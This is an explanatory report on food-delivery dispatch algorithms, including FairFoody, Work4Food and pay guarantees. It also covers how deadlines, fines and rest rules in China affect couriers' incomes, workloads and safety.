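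If couriers all earned the same income, someone who worked two hours would earn as much as someone who worked eight, so nobody would have a reason to work a long shift. Some systems still move towards equal income. For example, *LLM-ODDR* (2025), a ride-hailing method that uses a large language model to match drivers with passengers, favours drivers with lower past earnings, though it also considers their idle time.

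*FairFoody* aims for equal income per logged-in hour. It draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that people's incomes should be allowed to reflect their choices and effort but not their luck. The paper rejects equal total income, and also a rule loosely based on the philosopher John Rawls that would give each new order to the lowest earner, because neither considers hours worked.

### FairFoody: equal pay per logged-in hour

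The researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi had six days of records from a major food-delivery platform in three Indian cities. They calculated what each courier would have earned if FoodMatch, an earlier algorithm that minimises delivery time, had assigned the orders. They didn't use couriers' actual pay.

The resulting hourly incomes were very unequal, with a Gini coefficient between 0.51 and 0.56. The coefficient is 0 when everyone earns the same and 1 when one person earns everything. It would be 0.5 if half of the couriers earned nothing and the other half shared the money equally.

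The clearest difference between the top and lowest earners was where they worked. In one city, for example, top earners mostly worked in the west, where customers placed more orders. Differences in hours can't explain the earnings gap, because the figures are already per hour. Top earners also weren't noticeably more active at lunch and dinner, and in one city the lowest earners worked more of the lunch period.

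FairFoody defines hourly income as:

income per logged-in hour = (w₁ × driving time + w₂ × waiting time at restaurants) ÷ logged-in time

The researchers weight driving time at 1 (w₁) and waiting time at 0.8 (w₂). A courier who drives for 13 minutes and waits for two during 25 logged-in minutes therefore gets 14.6 minutes' worth of pay, or 58% of the full rate. They aim to minimise the gap between the highest and lowest hourly incomes, while limiting how much further away the chosen courier can be than the nearest one.

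Finding the best answer is hard even with two couriers, because it includes the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals. No known method solves every case of that problem quickly. FairFoody therefore uses a shortcut, which it repeats every three minutes:

1. It collects the unassigned orders and groups some of them if there are too many for the available couriers.
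2. For each courier within range, it calculates what her average hourly income would be after the delivery.
3. It subtracts the lowest current hourly income among all couriers, and chooses the set of pairings with the smallest total.

Suppose Gita and Hari have each been logged in for an hour. Gita has earned $10 and Hari $18. A new order would take either of them 30 minutes and pay $8, bringing Gita's average to $12 an hour and Hari's to $17.33. If the lowest current income is $10, their scores are 2 and 7.33. Gita's is lower, so she gets the order if she is close enough to the restaurant. If the limit is twice the nearest courier's distance, and Hari is the nearest at one kilometre, Gita must be within two kilometres.

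At quiet times there aren't enough orders for everyone, so the software balances incomes over a longer period. A courier who gets no order in one round has a lower average income going into the next, which makes her more likely to get one then.

FairFoody also drops the rule that ties each courier to a zone. Couriers had complained that they got no orders outside their chosen zone, so after a delivery elsewhere they rode back unpaid. Under FairFoody, a courier can take her next order wherever she finished the last one. Deliveries spread couriers around the city, even though the software doesn't move idle couriers to busier districts.

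| | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, FoodMatch | 0.518 | 0.512 | 0.562 |
| Gini coefficient, FairFoody | 0.035 | 0.047 | 0.035 |
| Average delivery time | 15.2 → 15.4 min | 15.4 → 15.5 min | 16.0 → 16.2 min |
| Orders in six days, median courier | 29 → 51.5 | 33 → 61 | 31 → 64 |
| Orders in six days, 95th percentile | 205 → 88 | 264 → 115 | 250 → 95 |

(The percentiles rank couriers by hourly income.)

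A Gini coefficient of 0.04 is very low, equivalent to half of the couriers earning $9.20 an hour and the other half $10.80. But a few large differences remained, because the gap between the highest and lowest incomes fell by only 43% to 65%.

Customers hardly noticed because restaurants took eight to ten minutes to prepare an average meal. If the food needs nine minutes, a courier eight minutes away can deliver it as soon as one who is two minutes away.

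Each day, 71% to 79% of couriers earned more than under their original allocation, and roughly a quarter earned less. The researchers compared how much longer than the shortest possible time each group's deliveries took, and the averages differed by only 11 to 68 seconds. They conclude that the couriers who lost income had originally earned more because of where they worked, not because they were better at the job.

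### Equal pay can mean more driving

In *Gigs with Guarantees*, the same six researchers (Nair, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) reran both algorithms on data from the same three cities. To deliver the same orders, couriers spent 29% to 41% more time driving and waiting at restaurants under FairFoody than under FoodMatch. Carbon dioxide emissions, calculated from the distance travelled, were about 50% higher.

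The short delivery times had hidden this cost, since much of the extra riding took place while the food was cooking.

The extra driving also helps explain why so many couriers gained. Pay in these models depends on time spent driving and waiting, so longer trips to restaurants increase total pay. In City B, the platform paid couriers 41% more for the same deliveries. With a fixed fee per order, total pay would have stayed the same, and couriers would have driven farther for no extra pay and covered the fuel themselves.

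Incomes in the rerun were also somewhat less equal than in the original paper. FairFoody's Gini coefficients were 0.07 to 0.10, still far below FoodMatch's 0.60 to 0.65.

Sharing orders between couriers can add travel. If two customers live one and two kilometres along the same road from a depot, a single courier can visit both in a four-kilometre round trip. If two couriers take one customer each, they ride two and four kilometres, or six in total. The courier who visits the further customer saves no distance, because she passes the nearer one anyway.

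In *The Algorithmic Landscape of Fair and Efficient Distribution of Delivery Orders*, Hosseini and Schierreich (2025) call the second arrangement wasteful and prove that avoiding such waste can conflict with rules that keep everyone's load nearly equal. Avoiding waste is compatible with a weaker rule that only minimises the heaviest load, since somebody has to ride four kilometres either way. Their model treats deliveries as a burden, which suits workers on a fixed salary, but a courier paid per order might want the two-kilometre trip.

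### A guaranteed minimum

Nair and colleagues' alternative, Work4Food, guarantees each courier a minimum amount of work per logged-in hour. If she gets less, the platform pays her for the missing minutes.

Under this guarantee, the cost of assigning an order depends on how much the courier has already worked. Suppose couriers are guaranteed pay for 25 minutes of work per hour. After two hours, a courier who has worked only 30 minutes is 20 minutes short. Giving her a 15-minute order costs the platform nothing extra, because it would have to pay her for that time anyway. Giving the same order to someone who has already worked 55 minutes would cost 15 minutes' extra pay. The software adds this cost to a penalty for late delivery and finds the set of assignments with the lowest total. Unlike FairFoody, this method therefore discourages unnecessary driving.

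The platform must also choose the size of the guarantee. Suppose 100 couriers are logged in for an hour, their orders need 40 hours of work in total, and the minimum wage is $12.

| Guaranteed work per hour | Pay per hour of work | Pay for work | Top-ups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | $60 | $2,400 | $0 | $2,400 |
| 24 minutes | $30 | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 |
| 30 minutes | $24 | $960 | $240 | $1,200 |

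If the platform guarantees only 12 minutes of work, it must pay $60 per hour of work for the courier to earn the full $12. A guarantee of 24 minutes exactly matches the available work. A larger guarantee costs the same in total, but can leave the work itself less evenly shared. Nair and colleagues prove that matching the guarantee to the available work minimises cost, provided that the software can spread the work as intended. New York uses similar arithmetic, dividing its minimum by 0.6 to set the rate for trip time.

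Here are the results for City B, with payments under FoodMatch set to 100:

| | FoodMatch | FairFoody | Work4Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Average delivery time | 15.9 min | 16.1 min | 16.7 min |
| Working time per courier | 2.31 hours | 3.26 hours | 2.19 hours |
| Carbon dioxide | 245 tonnes | 364 tonnes | 239 tonnes |
| Payments to couriers | 100 | 141 | 106 |

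Work4Food made incomes about as equal as FairFoody did, without FairFoody's extra driving. Deliveries took about 48 seconds longer than under FoodMatch in all three cities. In City C, the share of deliveries arriving after the 45-minute limit rose from 0.28% to 0.56%.

The paper also reports that Work4Food cuts the platform's costs by up to 25%. That comparison applies the same pay guarantee to all three algorithms, so under FoodMatch the platform has to make large top-up payments to couriers who get little work. In the table, only Work4Food's payments include top-ups, and it costs 6% more than FoodMatch. A platform that currently guarantees nothing would therefore pay more by switching to Work4Food, at least in City B.

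Much of FairFoody's extra driving seems to have been unnecessary. In City A, Work4Food achieved a Gini coefficient of 0.02, compared with FairFoody's 0.07, when its guarantee was set a third above the available work. Couriers worked 20% less, and the average delivery took only about ten seconds longer.

### Why a guarantee requires limits on logins

In the example, the lowest possible cost is $1,200, or 100 logged-in hours at $12 an hour. If another 50 couriers log in and customers don't order more, the cost rises to $1,800. If the platform still has only $1,200 to spend, it can pay only $8 an hour. Better dispatch can't solve this, because there is no extra work to assign.

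The problem was severe in City B, where couriers had an order for only about a quarter of their logged-in time. To guarantee them the minimum wage for all their logged-in time, the platform would have to pay about four times that wage for each hour they spent on orders.

One version of Work4Food therefore turns some couriers away. Each courier says how long she plans to stay online. A statistical model uses her location and hours, the number of couriers online and the number of orders to predict how much work she will get. If the prediction is below the guarantee, she can't log in. Turning couriers away cut top-up payments by up to 70%, but in City A it also lengthened the average delivery from 16.5 to 17.1 minutes.

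The prediction depends partly on location, so a courier in a quiet district may have less chance of getting in. FairFoody tried to remove that kind of disadvantage, but entry limits could bring it back in a harsher form.

Measuring equality only among active couriers can also hide the effect on people the platform doesn't admit. Suppose 150 people want to work and the platform admits 100, who each earn $12. The Gini coefficient is 0 among active couriers, but 0.33 when the 50 who earn nothing are included. The same issue arose under New York's pay rule when apps began to limit logins.

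### Real couriers can quit, refuse and change their hours

*FairFoody* and *Gigs with Guarantees* both replay real orders in simulation. The simulated couriers never quit, refuse an order or change their hours in response to what they earn. Any of these responses could alter the results.

The couriers most likely to quit under FairFoody are those who lose the most. In City C, a courier at the 95th percentile of hourly income delivered 250 orders in six days under FoodMatch, but 95 under FairFoody. If many such couriers quit, the rest would get more orders and customers would wait longer. When the researchers removed couriers at random, incomes became more equal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, but deliveries slowed, and quitting could have the same effects.

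A courier on a fixed fee may refuse a distant pickup, forcing the software to find someone else. One refusal may not delay the meal if the food is still cooking, but several could. Refusals also cause problems for a system that gives priority to low earners, such as FairFoody, because a courier who keeps declining orders looks underpaid and would keep getting priority. Under a pay guarantee, she could log in, decline everything and collect the top-up unless the platform limited refusals, as DoorDash does in Earn by Time.

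*Partially Observable Learning for Multi-Platform Dispatch Optimization* argues that dispatch methods that assume couriers must accept every order perform much worse when couriers can refuse orders and work for competing platforms. The paper doesn't test fairness, but its warning applies to both Indian simulations.

When dispatch balances couriers' incomes over time, they have more reason to log in when there is little work. Suppose Ivo waits through a quiet afternoon and earns almost nothing, while Jana logs in only for dinner. Ivo's low average income then gives him priority over Jana for evening orders. If couriers notice this, more of them will log in during the afternoon, when the platform doesn't need them, and those who can work only at dinner will lose orders.

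A guarantee could have an even stronger effect. A change at Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, shows how much drivers may adjust their hours. In February 2024, Lyft guaranteed drivers in its major markets at least 70% of what riders paid each week after external fees, and began showing how it divided each fare. Lyft extended the same terms to other markets three months later.

In *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026) compared one major market with two neighbouring ones, using data on about 47 million rides. They estimate that the change raised drivers' weekly hours by 8.6% to 33.3%, depending on the method. If logged-in hours in the $1,200 example grew by that much, the guarantee would cost about $1,300 to $1,600.

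Lyft's drivers also completed more trips per hour and earned more per hour. Riders opened the app more often and completed more of the rides they requested, so the extra drivers helped create extra work. A food platform might get some of the same benefit if more couriers meant faster deliveries.

But Lyft guaranteed drivers a share of fares and did not pay them for idle time, so extra drivers without passengers cost it nothing. Preliminary results also suggest that drivers who used several apps responded more strongly, which would mean that some of the added hours came from competitors. In that case, the effect would be smaller if every company made the same change.

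### How much equality can a small budget buy?

Researchers have also tried limiting cost and finding the fairest allocation of work within that limit. Sobhanan, Charkhgard and Dayarian designed such a system for companies that use independent drivers to deliver orders from a depot (*Equity-Driven Workload Allocation for Crowdsourced Last-Mile Delivery*, 2026).

In numerical experiments for the 2024 version of the paper, Sobhanan and colleagues improved equity by up to 39% over a working day while raising costs by no more than 2.5%. When they allowed costs to rise by up to 10%, the improvement reached about 70%, so most of the gain came from the first small increase in cost. The equity percentages refer to a statistical measure of inequality and don't mean that anyone's pay rose by 39%.

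Sobhanan and colleagues also point out that FairFoody's stated objective depends only on the highest and lowest incomes. It is therefore the same for hourly incomes of $10, $10 and $20 as for $10, $15 and $20, although the middle courier earns $5 more in the second case. In their experiments, the coefficient of variation, which divides the spread of all the values by their average, worked best.

They assume the company pays for greater equality. Even so, some drivers lose work to others, and those with larger vehicles may find this discouraging. The losses were smallest when the company used as few drivers as possible. This matches the conclusion of *Gigs with Guarantees* on food delivery, although here the company doesn't have to guarantee a minimum wage.

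Earlier simulations also found that sharing work more equally reduced efficiency only slightly. The method in *Fair Task Allocation in Crowdsourced Delivery* (2018) assigned 96.9% as many tasks as a benchmark that ignored fairness and assigned as many as possible.

Equal treatment can also lead to a loss when some orders are much less profitable than others and the platform ignores the difference. *Coordination of competitive robots and workers in on-demand logistics services* (2026) calls this loss the "price of equity". It suggests giving robots the less profitable orders, such as those with difficult pickups, and keeping the more valuable ones for people. That might raise workers' pay per order, but they could still earn less in total if the robots took too many orders.

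### A live test with parcel drivers

The closest live test took place at Ninja Van, a parcel company in Southeast Asia, and measured workloads rather than incomes. Each of the company's delivery stations serves its own zone. In the test city, drivers at some stations averaged more than ten hours on their routes, while drivers at many others averaged about five hours for similar pay.

In *Redesigning Zoning Systems for Equitable and Efficient Last-Mile Delivery at Ninja Van*, Carlsson, Lim and colleagues (2025) redrew the company's delivery zones to shorten the longest working day. Their software predicted sorting, travel and delivery times, then moved customer addresses between stations. It couldn't move drivers or add stations. Ninja Van introduced the new zones in November 2023, and the researchers compared changes at the rezoned stations with changes at stations that kept their old zones.

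The time from sorting the first parcel to the last driver's return fell by 6.6% on average, and drivers' delivery time fell by 3.5%, or 21 minutes on a ten-hour route. Splitting the work more fairly didn't slow Ninja Van's deliveries, probably because staff had drawn the old zones by hand without fully accounting for travel distances. A platform whose dispatch already minimises travel would have less room to improve in this way.

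The result also doesn't carry over directly to food couriers' pay. Ninja Van's drivers gain when they finish the same job sooner for similar money, but a courier paid per order loses income when the software assigns some of her orders to someone else.

The Chinese food delivery platform Ele.me has promised couriers a minimum income rather than equal shares. Its September 2025 agreement with couriers' representatives commits it to keeping income during normal working hours at or above local minimum wages, according to Deep News' *Ele.me Plans Nationwide Coverage of Pension and Medical Insurance Subsidies* (2025). The platform is to do this by changing its pricing algorithm and supervising the companies that manage couriers. The cost will depend partly on whether "normal working hours" include the time couriers spend waiting for orders.

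## Does tighter dispatch make the work harder or more dangerous?

Tighter dispatch probably makes a full-time courier's day harder, but the evidence on injuries and fatigue doesn't separate its effects from those of deadlines, pay per order and long hours. Chinese surveys link longer hours and more daily orders to illness, and longer hours to stress and fatigue. In Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, couriers ran fewer red lights and had fewer crashes after an app began extending their deadlines to cover waits at traffic lights, but this is evidence about deadlines rather than dispatch. Carrying more orders at once or having less idle time could plausibly cause harm too, but these studies don't measure those effects.

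### Shorter routes, longer days

A courier's workload depends on how many orders she carries at once, how long she has for each, how far she rides, how many hours she works and how much rest she gets. Dispatch can improve one of these while making another worse.

At Meituan, distance per order fell by 24% between 2019 and 2022, while a full-time courier's daily orders rose by 110%. If distance per order fell equally for full-time couriers, they rode about 60% further per day (0.76 × 2.10 ≈ 1.60), because the increase in orders more than offset the shorter distances.

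Raising utilisation from 50% to 80% cuts idle time in a ten-hour day from five hours to two. Couriers spend some of their idle time riding between orders, but a courier who goes straight from one trip to the next has fewer chances to eat, drink or sit down.

When a courier carries several orders at once, one small delay can make all of them late. Suppose she has five meals, each on course to arrive two minutes before its deadline, and the first customer takes four minutes to come to the door. All five meals are now two minutes late. If she had been carrying one meal, only one would be late. Chen Dan, a courier in Suzhou, says that she holds several orders at peak times and that a mistake with any of them can use up the time for the next, according to 央视新闻's *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster.

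### What surveys find about illness and fatigue

Mao, Tian and Liu (2025) surveyed 1,092 couriers in Beijing, Shanghai and Jinan for *The association between workloads and health hazard among delivery riders in China*. On average, the couriers worked 10.1 hours and delivered 39 orders a day. Half said the job had caused them at least one illness, most often stomach and bowel disorders, COVID-19 or sunstroke.

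Each extra daily order was associated with a 0.2 percentage point increase in the probability of reporting an illness, and each extra hour of work with a 1.2 point increase. A courier who delivers ten more orders a day than a colleague is therefore about two percentage points more likely to report an illness. Both estimates are barely statistically significant.

The researchers tested orders and hours in separate regressions, so their results don't show whether delivering 40 orders in eight hours is worse than delivering them in ten, which is the comparison that matters for dispatch. The survey covered any illness since the courier started the job, but the researchers didn't control for how long ago the courier started.

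Mao and colleagues found a weaker link between hours and illness where platforms imposed more requirements, such as delivery zones and fixed shifts. They conclude that these requirements can protect couriers, but the paper's coefficients suggest that the requirements were associated with less illness only among couriers who worked more than about 12 hours a day. At ten hours, couriers who faced more requirements reported more illness.

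Xu, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*, reviewed 47 sources, including these two surveys:

- In Guangzhou, couriers worked a median of 63 hours a week. About 41% had cumulative fatigue, 35% had symptoms of insomnia and 30% had occupational stress. Fatigue and stress were significantly more common among those who worked at least 55 hours, though the review's summary doesn't say by how much.
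- In Shenyang, 31% of 1,050 couriers reported physical symptoms, mainly pain in the back, wrists and knees, stomach trouble and sore muscles. A figure like this doesn't show how much of the pain comes from the job.

Long hours also occur where couriers deliver much less per hour. The 191 Malaysian couriers in *Assessing Ergonomic Risks* worked 10.2 hours a day, 6.1 days a week, or about 62 hours a week. They made 18.9 trips a day, around half as many as the orders in Mao and colleagues' sample, although some trips may have included more than one order.

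The evidence on injuries has the same limits. Xu and colleagues cite one study that linked heavier workloads and greater dependence on platform income to a higher risk of injury. In another, from Hangzhou, couriers took risks on the road even when they thought a crash was likely, mainly because of income pressure and strict deadlines. Dispatch may add to both pressures, but a courier paid per order has a reason to hurry under any dispatch system. Xu and colleagues say in their review that most studies rely on what couriers report about their own work at one point in time, and that few test whether changing the work improves health. *Workers' Health under Algorithmic Management* made a similar criticism of earlier research, much of which listed sources of stress without systematically measuring health.

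### From the 2020 dispute to the end of late fines

Shrinking delivery times became a national controversy in China in September 2020, when the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation called "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System". It described couriers speeding, riding against traffic and running red lights to meet ever-shorter deadlines. Ele.me responded with a button that let customers offer five or ten extra minutes, and critics accused it of passing the problem on to customers. Meituan promised couriers eight minutes of flexibility.

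Better dispatch can shorten a delivery without making anyone rush, for example by sending a closer courier. But the work can become more dangerous if a platform bases its deadlines on past delivery times. If some couriers were fast because they ran red lights, others may have to do the same to meet the next deadline.

Meituan has since replaced fines for lateness with points. It began with its full-time couriers in 2022 and tested a version for crowdsourced couriers in the city of Quanzhou in December 2024 (赵, 2026, *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*). Couriers now lose points for late deliveries and gain them for punctual ones. Those with too few points have to take training or stop receiving orders for a time. Meituan says the change reached the whole country in 2025 (云飞, 2026, *美团推进算法治理优化*).

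In November 2026 the national trade union federation announced agreements with 18 platforms, under which Meituan and Taobao Shangou (formerly Ele.me) had both stopped fining couriers for late deliveries, according to 甬派's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026).

Couriers can still lose money for being late. Taobao Shangou pays bonuses to couriers whose service score is high enough. In 中国之声's state radio report *全国首创！江苏苏州外卖骑手等红灯不计入配送时间* (2026), one courier said that platforms set punctuality targets for each area and even each delivery station, and that missing them may affect income. On one platform that Mao and colleagues describe, couriers with the most points earned 0.5 yuan more per order than those with the fewest, or nearly 20 yuan more a day at 39 orders.

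甬派 reports how service changed after fines ended, but not whether couriers rode more safely. In some pilot cities, late orders rose by "about 0.8%" and complaints fell by 12%. The report doesn't give a source for these figures or say whether the 0.8% means percentage points. If the figures are right, the fines had done little to get meals delivered on time.

### Longer deadlines

China's market regulator issued a national standard for delivery platforms in December 2025. It is only a recommendation, but Meituan, JD and Taobao said they would adopt it, according to Cheng's *New rules for food delivery sector* (2025). Under the standard, platforms should assume an average speed of no more than 15 kilometres an hour when they calculate deadlines for e-bikes, according to *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (上海市市场监督管理局, 2026), a letter from Shanghai's market regulator. The standard doesn't set a minimum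 delivery time.

Shanghai has had a minimum time allowance for deliveries since 2023, set out in industry guidelines drawn up with official guidance. Couriers should get at least 30 minutes for deliveries of up to three kilometres, and at least 45 for those between three and five. At 15 kilometres an hour, a three-kilometre ride takes 12 minutes, which leaves 18 for waiting at the restaurant, climbing stairs and dealing with any problems. The regulator says the main platforms follow the 30-minute rule.

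央视新闻's *外卖平台“破卷向善” 三大平台将在京率先落地“红灯停表”* (2026) lists further promises that three platforms made in Beijing in August 2026. The platforms said they would use the 15-kilometre assumption, allow more time in bad weather and when an order passes from one courier to another, and stop lowering couriers' service scores when a slow restaurant makes an order late. These were announcements, with no results reported. But one courier in Tianjin noticed that orders normally limited to 30 minutes allowed about 50 in heavy rain, according to Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026).

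Meituan gave some restaurants free devices to help reduce waits for food, and it also adjusted its dispatch rules. It reports that couriers' waits at those restaurants fell by 18% from a year earlier, which could ease time pressure, but it gives no comparison group.

A longer deadline doesn't necessarily mean a calmer trip, because dispatch software can use the extra time to add another order. If every deadline moves back by ten minutes and a fourth order adds six minutes to the route, the courier gains only four minutes and has one more meal to deliver. Limits on the number of orders would prevent this. A member of Shanghai's legislature asked for such limits, and the city's reply, *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (上海市市场监督管理局, 2026), cited the 30-minute rule and couriers' safety scores. When couriers have low scores, Meituan restricts their orders or sends them for training.

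Taobao Shangou says its rate of combining orders along the same route is above 90%. That should reduce detours, but the figure doesn't show how many orders a courier carries at once.

### Red lights in Suzhou

Suzhou had between 65,000 and 70,000 delivery couriers in the first half of 2026. In those six months, police recorded 65,300 traffic violations by couriers and more than 6,800 crashes. That is about one violation per courier and one crash for every ten couriers.

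On 31 July, Meituan began extending couriers' deadlines by the time they actually wait at red lights at 1,100 junctions. Earlier deadlines had allowed only for the average wait. Traffic police share the state of the signals, and the app combines this with the courier's location. The extra time applies to every order the courier is carrying. On one of Chen's orders, the app recorded waits of 2 minutes 9 seconds, and by the time she completed the second order, she had gained four minutes in all.

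Red-light running by couriers in urban Suzhou fell by 27.5% and crashes involving couriers fell by 12.4% over nearly a month after the launch, compared with an equally long period before it, according to police figures reported by 央视新闻. The city had averaged more than 1,100 such crashes a month, so the fall in crashes is probably too large to be due to chance.

The new deadlines may not have caused the whole drop in crashes. The comparison has no control group, and the police figures aren't adjusted for how much couriers rode. Xinhua reports that a typhoon hit Suzhou in early August and that some areas suspended deliveries, which would have reduced crashes even without the new deadlines. The city had also announced rewards for safe riding and limits on long shifts in the same package, according to 紫牛新闻's *全国首创！苏州新规为外卖骑手“松绑” ，等红灯计入配送时长* (2026).

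Couriers' own explanations suggest that deadlines have some effect on whether they break traffic rules. *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, a text-mining study of what Chinese couriers say about their work, found that many said they would stop breaking traffic rules if they had enough time. Accounts from Suzhou are specific, though people may prefer to blame the app for their own choices. Teng Lei, who has delivered for ten years, told a meeting organised by Meituan that he used to run red lights when he was a minute or two short. Now, with five or six orders in hand, he waits because every order's deadline is extended, according to 紫牛新闻's *美团骑手恳谈会在苏州举办， “红灯停表”上线20天* (2026). At his station, red-light running fell by 20.9% from the previous month.

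Teng also said he had run red lights to fit in more orders and earn more. The new rule doesn't remove that incentive, since a courier paid per order still gains from every minute saved. The rule also works only when navigation is on, and some experienced couriers leave navigation off because they know the roads.

### Rest limits and what couriers think of them

The national standard also covers rest, but platforms allow much longer days than it recommends.

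| Rule | After 4 hours | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| National standard, recommended | Alert, then normally no new orders for 20 minutes | Normally 8 hours, with one day off a week |
| Meituan | Not stated in its June 2026 account | Reminder at 8 hours, forced offline at 12 |
| Taobao Shangou in Shanghai | Reminder | Forced offline for 20 minutes at 11 hours |
| A leading platform in Xiamen | Reminder | Another reminder at 8 hours, no more orders that day after 10 |

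(The details of the standard come from 观察者网's *安徽合肥：外卖员连续送单超4小时，20分钟内将不再派单* (2026), which also reports that the city of Hefei adopted the four-hour rule in September 2026.)

Meituan's app stops couriers after 12 hours, but it counts only the time when they have an order. A courier who has an order for 80% of her logged-in time could therefore be at work for 15 hours before the app stops her, and could then log in to another app.

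Many couriers don't want compulsory breaks. A draft law in Xiamen would have made platforms stop sending couriers orders for at least 30 minutes after four hours of continuous work. More than 70% of the couriers who answered a questionnaire opposed it and said they should choose when to rest (郑, 2026, *厦门：特区立法护航“外卖小哥”*). Officials also recognised that couriers could switch to another platform during the break. They dropped the rule, and the final law, in force since January 2026, asks companies to set reasonable workloads and ensure necessary rest.

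The article doesn't say how many people answered that questionnaire. An earlier survey for the same law received 4,727 replies from platform workers, who named the difficulty of getting rest among their main concerns. The two results are compatible, because a courier may want more rest but not want the app to impose it during dinner, when she earns most. At the average pace in Mao and colleagues' survey, a courier loses about two orders by taking a 30-minute break, and would lose more at peak times.

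Idle time between orders is a poor substitute for a break if the courier can't refuse the next one. Mao and colleagues write that full-time couriers in China aren't allowed to refuse assigned orders, though they can transfer up to three a day to colleagues. Crowdsourced couriers can refuse, but the system records refusals and sends fewer orders to those who refuse often. A crowdsourced courier who needs a rest may therefore accept an order to avoid losing later ones, so high acceptance rates on Meituan don't show that these couriers were content with the workload.
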